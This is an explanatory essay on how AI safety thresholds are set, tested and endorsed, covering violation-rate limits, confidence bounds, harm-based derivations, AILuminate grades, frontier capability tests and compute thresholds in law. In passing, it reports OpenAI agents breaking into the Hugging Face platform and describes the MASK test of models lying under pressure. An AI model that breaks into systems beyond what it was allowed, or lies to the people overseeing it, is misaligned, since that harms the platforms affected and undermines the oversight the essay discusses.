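# How safety thresholds for AI systems are derived, tested and endorsed by external bodies

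## What a safety threshold is and what a claim to meet one says

A safety threshold for an AI system is a stated level of some measured quantity beyond which a developer may not train, release or use the system, or must add safeguards before continuing. The quantity might be the number of calculations used in training, a score on a test of hacking skill, or the share of answers that break a written rule. As with a speed limit, somebody chooses both the quantity and the level.

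Thresholds became central to AI governance in 2024, when developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Among other things, they promised to set out the points at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the frontier companies have since adopted these commitments, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the safety frameworks in which companies publish their thresholds. But the paper also finds that companies set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often rely on internal tests that make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one.

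In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford asked 166 experts for their views on 98 statements about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and that outsiders should be able to verify them, but reached no consensus on what would justify any particular threshold.

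### Four kinds of threshold

Risk thresholds are the kind most closely related to what people worry about. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its size, so a risk threshold might cap the yearly chance of an accident that kills more than a given number of people. Aviation regulators use limits of this form, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, observes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood failure modes. AI developers have little historical data and face failures that may have no precedent, which is why the Forum considers risk thresholds hard to put into practice, even though it also considers them the most direct kind.

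A violation-rate threshold limits how often an AI system breaks a safety rule, regardless of how much harm each violation does. A violation is any output or action that breaks the rule. The violation rate, *p*, is the true share of uses that end in a violation, and the limit, *p*₀, is the highest rate that the threshold permits. A public example is AILuminate, a standard test for chatbots from the consortium MLCommons. Its official version has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, and gives each chatbot one of five grades. For the top grade, "Excellent", fewer than 0.1% of a chatbot's responses may be violations. MLCommons describes this level as the "current ideal goal" in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Whether 0.1% is a good rate depends on the rule, since a rate that would be excellent for rude remarks would be alarming for working nerve-agent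 recipes.

Capability thresholds concern what a system can do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI has one for models that can automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". These thresholds are the most common kind in frontier developers' frameworks. Most developers' policies describe dangerous capabilities and compare them with the results of model evaluations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. A model can be far over a capability threshold and still have a very low violation rate if its safeguards block nearly every attempt to use the dangerous capability. Some practitioners count the safeguards as part of the threshold, as Schuett and colleagues note, while others use the term for the capability alone.

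Compute thresholds are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, which is the measure most remote from harm. Developers can measure this number easily and forecast it before training starts. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a small model may be more dangerous than a large one. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely. The experts in the survey disagreed about much else concerning compute, but they widely agreed that it should not by itself determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

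The boundaries between these kinds are sometimes blurred. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is close to a risk threshold, while OpenAI's refers to a skill. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Developers are also still proposing new quantities for setting thresholds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for basing shared safety standards on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss figures, but he expressed reservations about basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend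 on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so it is best treated as an early and indirect sign of capability.

### The six parts of a claim

A developer might announce, "The system meets an endorsed safety threshold, with zero violations in testing." The mention of violations suggests that the threshold applies to the violation rate. A reader needs six pieces of information to understand the claim, and the announcement includes at most one of them.

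The first is the forbidden event, or "violation", which is defined by a written rule and a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the rule. A narrow rule or a lenient judge will produce fewer violations from the same outputs. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers take positions when they settle what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is an opinion piece about European enforcement, but the observation holds for any claim of this type.

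A rate also depends on its unit, such as answers or conversations. Take 1,000 conversations of twenty answers each. A limit of 0.1% of *answers* allows twenty violations among the 20,000 answers, and those could fall in twenty different conversations. A limit of 0.1% of *conversations* allows a violation in only one conversation, so it can be twenty times as strict. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages did. These figures describe users' messages, not violations by the model. For a machine that runs continuously, the natural unit may be an hour or a year of operation, and a limit per year also depends on how heavily people use the machine.

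The third part is the limit, which readers can't infer from the word "threshold" alone. A system that meets a limit of 5% and one that meets a limit of 0.001% both "meet a safety threshold".

The test matters as much as the limit. A reader would want to know which prompts the testers used, how often they repeated them, and exactly what system they tested. MLCommons defines the system under test as a complete, fixed chatbot, including any filters around the model and all the settings, and it treats any change that affects the path from prompt to response as creating a different system. If a developer rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions after the test, the result does not apply to the revised chatbot. AILuminate also tests only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so its 0.1% figure does not directly measure how a chatbot behaves later in a long conversation.

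The developer reports zero violations but doesn't give the number of attempts. The same announcement would be justified whether the developer had tested ten answers or ten million.

The last element is the endorsing body. An endorsement is any formal act by which an outside body adopts, recommends, approves or confirms a limit, a testing method or a particular result. In the announcement, "endorsed" modifies "threshold". A hurried reader will easily apply it to "zero violations" as well and conclude, without support from the sentence, that somebody independent checked the test.

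### An invented assistant

Suppose a company makes exactly this announcement about its public chat assistant, then supplies the missing parts when asked.

| Part of the claim | The assistant |
|---|---|
| Forbidden event | An answer with instructions that would help someone seriously injure a person |
| Unit | One answer |
| Limit | 0.1% of answers |
| Test | 100 prompts, with ten answers to each |
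| Result | No violation in 1,000 answers |
| Endorsing body | A standards body, which endorsed the limit |

The assistant is invented, but its limit is of the same order of magnitude as AILuminate's top grade, and the claim is more complete than many real ones. It still leaves three questions open. Why is the limit 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.001%? A round number may come from an estimate of tolerable harm, a comparison with other products, or just convenience. What does the clean test (one in which nobody recorded a violation) show about the answers that the assistant will give to the public? One violation in 1,000 answers is exactly 0.1%, but a test with none doesn't prove that the assistant is under its limit. And what did the standards body check before it endorsed the limit? It may have examined evidence about injuries, or it may have voted on a draft that the industry supplied.

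### Observed rates, true rates and confidence

The second of these questions depends on the difference between two rates. The observed rate is the share of violations among the answers that the testers collected, which is zero for the assistant. The true rate, *p*, is the share of all uses that end in a violation under the operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, tools and settings for which the safety claim is meant to hold. The limit applies to the true rate, but testers can measure only the observed rate because most of those uses have not happened yet.

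The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinction for tests of skill. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one figure without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's questions while the evidence is too weak to separate them on similar questions in general. For the assistant, asking each of the 100 prompts ten times improves the testers' estimate of how it handles those prompts much more than their estimate of how it would handle others.

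A test may also deliberately use cases that differ from everyday use. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the then-new version of GPT-5 was rated compliant with the company's desired behaviour 92% of the time. The evaluators had selected cases likely to provoke bad responses, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% does not estimate how often ordinary users received a bad response. Testing with prompts easier than real use would be more dangerous, because it would make the model look safer than it is.

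Even when the test prompts are a fair sample of real use, a system can pass by luck. One that breaks its rule once in 500 answers can give a few hundred answers without a violation. A test with no violations is therefore hardly any evidence against a very low violation rate, but it is strong evidence against a high one, since a system that failed one time in ten would almost certainly have failed at least once in the sample.

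Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound, the highest violation rate still compatible with the test result at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. The confidence level describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with a fresh sample each time, and the method's assumptions held, at least 95% of the upper bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate. The rest would be too low because, by chance, those samples contained unusually few violations. The testers couldn't tell from the results of a single test whether its bound was too low.

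People often misread a 95% confidence level as the share of the assistant's answers that are safe, or as the probability that this particular assistant is under its limit. The choice of 95% is a convention. A regulator who wants to be wrongly reassured less often can insist on 99%, but the same 1,000 clean answers will then support only a higher upper bound. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the judge overlooked a violation, or the prompts were unlike what the public types, the true rate may be above the bound whatever the confidence level.

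## Deriving a limit from the harm that would be tolerated

The most direct way to justify a limit such as the assistant's 0.1% is to begin with the harm and work backwards. The company, or a regulator, decides how much harm it would tolerate in a year and then calculates the violation rate that would produce that much. It needs three numbers:

- *H*, the number of harms it would tolerate per year
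- *N*, the number of uses per year
- *h*, the chance that a violation leads to the harm

A system with violation rate *p* commits *N* × *p* violations a year, which lead on average to *N* × *p* × *h* harms. The limit is the rate at which this product equals *H*:

*p*₀ = *H* / (*N* × *h*)

Suppose the assistant gives one billion answers a year, one in 1,000 violations leads to a serious injury, and the company would tolerate one such injury a year. Then *N* × *h* is one million, and the limit is one violation per million answers, or 0.0001%. The company's announced limit of 0.1% is a thousand times higher. At that rate, a billion answers could include a million violations, which would lead to about 1,000 serious injuries a year.

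### How far the answer moves

The company can count *N*, but the limit has to be revised as *N* changes. If use doubles, the limit has to halve to keep injuries at one a year, so an unrevised limit becomes too lax as use grows. *H* is a value judgment that measurement can't settle. It is also an average, so if injuries occur independently, a system exactly at its limit would cause none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%.

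The chance *h* is much harder to estimate. Nobody can measure it by experiment, and people who misuse an answer rarely report it. The company should also leave out injuries that would have happened anyway, for instance because the attacker would have found the same instructions on a website. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting with the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. An honest estimate of *h* could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

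| Chance that a violation leads to an injury | Limit that allows one injury a year | Injuries a year at a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The calculated limit varies by a factor of 10,000 across the table, but 0.1% is too high in every row. It would be right only if one violation in a million led to an injury. A very rough estimate of *h* can therefore be enough to reject 0.1% but not to choose between limits of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million.

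### Aviation's one in a billion

Engineers derived limits this way long before anyone did so for AI. In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) equates this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

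The derivation starts from accident records. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and about 10% of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. This gives a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all the systems together, which is then divided among the individual failures that could bring the plane down. The International Federation of Airworthiness assumes a typical large aircraft has 100 of these, so the limit for each is one per billion flight hours.

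The accident rate and the 10% share came from data, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is a round assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. The largest judgement was the regulators' decision to treat the historical accident rate as an acceptable target, when they could have demanded a rate ten times lower. This judgement is easy to miss because the historical rate is itself data.

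The limit of one in a billion also applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Applying it to a whole system is 100 times as strict as aviation's own target for systems. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem of scope in the US regulation of rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit permits almost the same total risk as the old ones, which added up to 90 in a million, even though the number itself is more than three times as high.

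Regulators have since extended aviation's one-in-a-billion figure to aircraft with hardly any accident record. The Federation notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Britain's two levels of individual risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, based its limits on the risk to one person. Koessler and colleagues report that the country's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

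In work published in 1992, the HSE looked at the risks that people accept in common activities such as driving. Road death rates can be measured, but it takes judgement to say that people who accept a risk when driving, where they have some control and get something in return, should accept a similar one from a power station. Deciding what is "grossly disproportionate" also takes a fresh judgement in every case, and critics have called the ALARP principle vague.

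Many regulators use one in a million as their threshold for individual risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have reviewed and copied the numbers of other industries or countries, and few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the number is right than it looks. For single accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million (British authorities, for the transport of dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (a Swiss agency, for tunnels and fixed installations).

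A limit on individual risk leads to a very different *H*. Suppose that the assistant's possible victims are the 60 million inhabitants of one country, and treat each serious injury as a death so that the British levels apply. A risk of one in a million per person then means 60 deaths a year. The 0.1% limit corresponds to 1,000 deaths, or a risk of one in 60,000 per person, which is inside the ALARP band. That limit is a thousand times too high for a company that would tolerate one death, but it may be tolerable on the British scale if the company has done all that is reasonably practicable. Products with very many users can cause many deaths while adding little to any one person's risk. The separate "societal" thresholds that many regulators use would not limit these deaths either, because they usually cover single events with many victims.

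### Proposals for AI systems

In the formula, a violation is one step away from harm. A cyberattack or a biological weapon takes many steps, and developers usually measure whether a model can help with some of them. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using the tolerated risk to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would first state the risk it accepts, for example a maximum increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. It would then map the paths from a model's abilities to that damage and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk becomes too high without further safeguards. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. The researchers point out that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict,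 since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, start from a "risk tolerance" and translate it into paired thresholds, one for a measurable sign of danger and one for a measurable sign that the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have a specific level of security against theft. The pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach the required level of protection, it must pause development.

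This is close to the formula for *p*₀. A more capable model raises *h*, because its instructions are more likely to work, so the developer has to lower *p* with better safeguards to keep the harm at *H*. The real numbers are hard to find. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for instance, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. A test built from those tasks would be easier to interpret than an ordinary benchmark, but only if the experts guessed well.

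In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, focus on what to do when the guesses are poor. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. One option is to compare the threshold with the upper end of the estimated range instead of the average. The assistant's company would then assume that one violation in ten leads to an injury, and its limit would drop to one in 100 million. For models that anyone can download, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model after releasing it. But their fully worked-out examples, on misinformation and automated AI research, use x, y and z in place of percentages, and they leave governments to decide how much harm is tolerable.

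The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often omit it.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the limit instead of the developer. In the first stage, the authority sets and publishes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Testing begins only after this, and the system passes if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the published probability. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit. Society implicitly accepts the deaths that remain at a given speed in exchange for mobility, whereas an authority that publishes a failure probability has to accept the remaining failures openly.

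The paper does not say how the authority should choose its number, which it treats as a question of governance, not engineering. Its example, an automatic braking system for cars, takes aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and divides it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. In aviation, one in a billion is already the result of such a division, so the borrowed limit is stricter than the original, and the example includes no estimate of road deaths to support it. The paper's test also covers only accidental variation in the inputs. It omits deliberate attacks, which matter a great deal for an assistant that might help one person injure another.

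### Who should choose the number

Schuett and colleagues asked the experts in their survey who should set thresholds, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were neutral on dividing the work so that, for example, governments set the outer bounds and companies set the details (−0.03).

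Respondents were lukewarm about every method of finding a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), the thresholds of other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) scored almost the same. Respondents were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour such as driving (−0.02), which was part of the HSE's approach. They gave more support to the British structure, with one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the ALARP rule in between (0.90). They also agreed more strongly that other industries' thresholds may not suit AI (0.82) than that AI should use them. The authors caution that the survey's design may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

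Respondents worried most about motive, agreeing that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). Under the formula, a company that both chooses *H* and estimates *h* can arrive at almost any limit it likes. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the total. For a biological attack, one might judge how much a model helps with acquiring the agent and another how much it helps with releasing it.

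### Can AI risk estimates bear the weight?

Many researchers doubt that anyone can estimate these risks well enough to derive a limit from them. Koessler and colleagues call this the key argument against the risk thresholds they favour. They point out that historical data are lacking, that the worst outcomes are rare, and that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody has even imagined many of the possible harms, so analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would need. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

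The usual reply is that developers still make the judgement when they leave out the number. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already define a risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, in a form that most outsiders cannot read. At a billion answers a year, the 0.1% limit set by the assistant's company allows a million violations. Anyone who defends that limit has to believe that 1,000 injuries a year are tolerable, that far fewer than one violation in 1,000 leads to an injury, or some mixture of the two, but the company has not said which.

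Thresholds stated in words have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 9% for its risk-modelling methodology. That developer's thresholds depend on phrases such as "significantly increase" and "meaningful risk", and it gives minimal detail on how it determined the probability or severity of the harm. A reader who would accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster but not a 5% chance cannot tell from such phrases whether to accept the thresholds.

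The reply is convincing about the hidden judgement, but it doesn't improve the estimates. How accurate they need to be depends on the decision. For the assistant, an estimate of *h* that might be wrong by a factor of 100 was enough to show that 0.1% is incompatible with one injury a year. The company could also improve that estimate after release, because incident reports could at least partly check a forecast of 1,000 injuries a year, but forecasts of a rare catastrophe can't be corrected this way. Estimates of total harm also omit harms that nobody has thought of, which tends to make the derived limit too lax. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions about frontier systems without determining them. That seems right for catastrophic risks but too cautious for common violations whose consequences can be counted.

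Researchers have begun to build the missing models, mainly for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a set of attack scenarios (nine, by Ziosi and colleagues' count). The cyber study first estimates the harm that attackers do without AI, then how that harm changes with a model's performance on Cybench and a second hacking test. Language models automate some of the estimates. The study then links the steps of each attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected probabilities, and draws many random samples from it to get a range for the total harm. This connects test scores to an amount of damage, a link that Campos and colleagues had to invent for their example, although much of it still depends on estimates by people or language models.

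*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a broader exercise, in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of a range of AI risks would be over five years, under two scenarios. They distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. These estimates could help a government decide which risks most need a threshold, but they do not give a company its *h*, because they describe the harm from AI as a whole, not from one product's violations. The study also ran into a difficulty with *H*. It covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to the loss of privacy, and acknowledges that comparing them means deciding, for example, how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey would avoid such comparisons by having different risk thresholds for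 different types of harm (1.22).

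## Limits set by comparison, by capability or by computing power

Many of the limits that developers and lawmakers use were set by picking a level of something easier to observe than harm, such as another model's violation rate, a test score or the size of a training run. They were not calculated from a tolerable level of harm, so they protect people only to the extent that the measured quantity corresponds to harm.

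### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with the 0.1% top grade, mostly grades chatbots by comparing them with other chatbots. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons sends a complete chatbot thousands of prompts written to provoke dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Several language models fine-tuned as judges decide whether each answer breaks a written standard, and people rate a small percentage of the answers to check the judges. MLCommons then compares the chatbot's violation rate with that of a reference system.

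MLCommons bases the reference rate on the best performers among what it calls "accessible" models, meaning ones that anybody can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The rate is therefore roughly the lowest risk that a developer could get by running a small free model on modest hardware. Four of the five grades are multiples of that rate. The last two columns of the table show what the grades would mean for two invented reference rates.

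| Grade | Rule | Reference rate of 2% | Reference rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |

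A chatbot that breaks the standard in 1.2% of its answers is graded "Good" in the third column and "Fair" in the fourth, although the chatbot and the risk to its users are unchanged. Its grade drops because small free models got better and MLCommons updated the reference. A chatbot could also become three times worse and keep its grade, if the reference became three times worse too. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1%. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, the threshold for "Very Good", which is half the reference rate, would also be 0.1%, and no chatbot could be graded "Very Good".

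A relative grade is linked to harm. If a company replaces a reference-quality chatbot with one that has half the violation rate, and people ask the new one the same questions, the company halves its violations. But this is no reassurance if the new chatbot attracts people who would otherwise have used none, or if the reference was too dangerous to begin with. The same difficulty arises when comparing a driverless car with a human driver. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that organisations study the top-performing systems to identify "achievable performance targets", but achievable performance may be much safer than the tolerable level or fall far short of it.

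Even the absolute level of 0.1% is only loosely related to harm, because it pools very different violations, from defamation to help with indiscriminate weapons. If a chatbot committed eleven violations in 12,000 answers, all of them on the 1,000 weapons prompts, its overall rate would be 0.09% but its rate on weapons would be 1.1%. MLCommons also reports results by category, which a buyer worried about weapons should read first. But these results are flawed too, because the scoring assumes that a bad answer belongs to the same category as its prompt. A defamation prompt can produce an answer that contains no defamation but helps somebody commit a crime.

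A system can also have a low violation rate because it fails to understand harmful requests. In a pilot that paired images with text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems appeared "safe by accident" for this reason. A developer who improved such a system's comprehension could raise its violation rate without changing its safeguards.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden because a developer who knew them could train a chatbot to refuse those prompts and little else. Developers get a separate practice set. Under their contracts, the prompt suppliers cannot license the same prompts to other customers. MLCommons also discourages developers from tuning a chatbot to refuse whole topics in the hazard list, and bars them from advertising a result for a system they have changed since the test. A developer who breaks the rules, even by accident, risks a permanent ban. Results from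 retired versions of the benchmark must carry a warning that they are obsolete, which partly solves the problem of the moving reference.

The judges' mistakes limit how finely the scale can distinguish between systems. Ghosh and colleagues report that the error band around a result can span several grades, and that it widens for worse systems because the judges mark safe answers as unsafe much more often than the reverse. Even a judge that marked only one safe answer in 500 as unsafe would record about 24 violations for a flawless chatbot over 12,000 prompts, and 12 are enough to miss "Excellent".

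### Two stated rates from xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published plain numerical limits in its risk management framework of August 2025. Before releasing a system, it required that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, which cover biological and chemical weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. Outsiders can check such numbers more easily than vague phrases, but the framework gave no derivation for either of them.

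The first limit, set by xAI, covers only answers to dangerous questions, while the invented assistant's 0.1% limit covers all answers. xAI's limit can therefore be stricter even though its percentage is fifty times as high. If one question in 10,000 is dangerous, a system that answers 5% of the dangerous questions commits a violation in 0.0005% of all its answers, which is one 200th of the assistant's limit.

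That comparison favors xAI, because an attacker who is refused can rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a refusal that holds against one wording may hold against many similar ones. Still, the harm depends on whether a determined person eventually gets useful help, which a rate per query doesn't measure. The rate also counts an answer that gives textbook chemistry the same as one that supplies a missing production step, if both queries are on the restricted list.

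MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it believes. Testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model takes to be true. They then pressure it to say otherwise, for instance by having it speak for a company with something to hide, and count how often it states the opposite of its earlier answer. xAI used the result as a sign of whether people might lose control of a model, reasoning that a model that lies is harder to oversee. But a model could lie for an employer in a role-play without deceiving the people testing it, or the reverse. Nothing in the framework suggests that a model becomes harder to control as its rate of lying rises from 49% to 51%. The limit of 1 in 2 makes more sense as a backstop against unusually dishonest models than as an estimate of how much lying is safe.

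### From a feared outcome to a test score

Frontier developers set capability thresholds by starting with a disaster and working back to something they can test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a developer usually starts with an outcome such as a biological attack, then specifies the capability that would make it much more likely, for example the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy a biological weapon. The developer commits in advance to treating this capability as an intolerable risk unless sufficient safeguards are in place.

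The last step is to find a test that shows whether a model has the capability. One option is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without it. Testers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards after deciding that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required those safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of the tests, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus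 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

Each translation in this chain can go wrong. The word "significantly" has to become a number, whose meaning depends on the scale chosen. A rise from 25% to 63% and a rise from 4% to 10% are both increases of about 2.5 times, but the first adds 38 percentage points and the second adds six. Graders scored written plans, but an attacker needs more than a good plan. A test like this could overstate the danger if laboratory work is the real obstacle, or understate it if the participants were less patient or less skilled with the model than an attacker would be.

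Unlike the formula for *p*₀, the method omits the final calculation. A developer that knows a model multiplies novices' scores by 2.5 still doesn't know how many novices will try, or how often a better plan leads to deaths. The threshold marks the point where the developer is no longer confident that the risk is small. That is a reasonable trigger for more safeguards, but it doesn't establish how strong they need to be.

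Capability tests are most useful when models fail them. A model that can't complete the easy parts of an attack is unlikely to help much with the whole, so a low score sets a rough upper limit on the risk. A high score removes that limit but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, developers rely partly on such limits to justify releases, and they are running out of tests hard enough to set them. The essay suggests testing models on previously unsolved problems, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. These would be hard to exhaust, but failing to solve an open problem in mathematics is poor evidence that a model can't help a novice with a pathogen.

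### Computing power in European and Californian law

Lawmakers have preferred thresholds based on training computation, which a developer can calculate before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then meet extra duties, including model evaluation and incident reporting. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, to define a frontier model, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. Both thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, and neither prohibits anything by itself.

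A common approximation shows what these numbers mean in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 10²⁵ operations. A developer could reach 10²⁶ by making both the model and the training text about three times as large.

More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage. The link between compute and capability has weakened. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that many used considerably fewer and that the figures include post-training, which makes them comparable with the Californian definition. Vladimir Nesov, another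 forum user, points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ may therefore still cover the strongest models while missing others that were at the frontier when released.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁵FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. He argued that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into that model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

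David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on smaller developers and could give better-funded laboratories an edge. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because if a developer can reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some frontier models are less than ten times above the threshold. The concern about cost remains, but a law could address it by also exempting developers with low revenue. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Neither he nor anyone else outside those rival companies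 can check this, since laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

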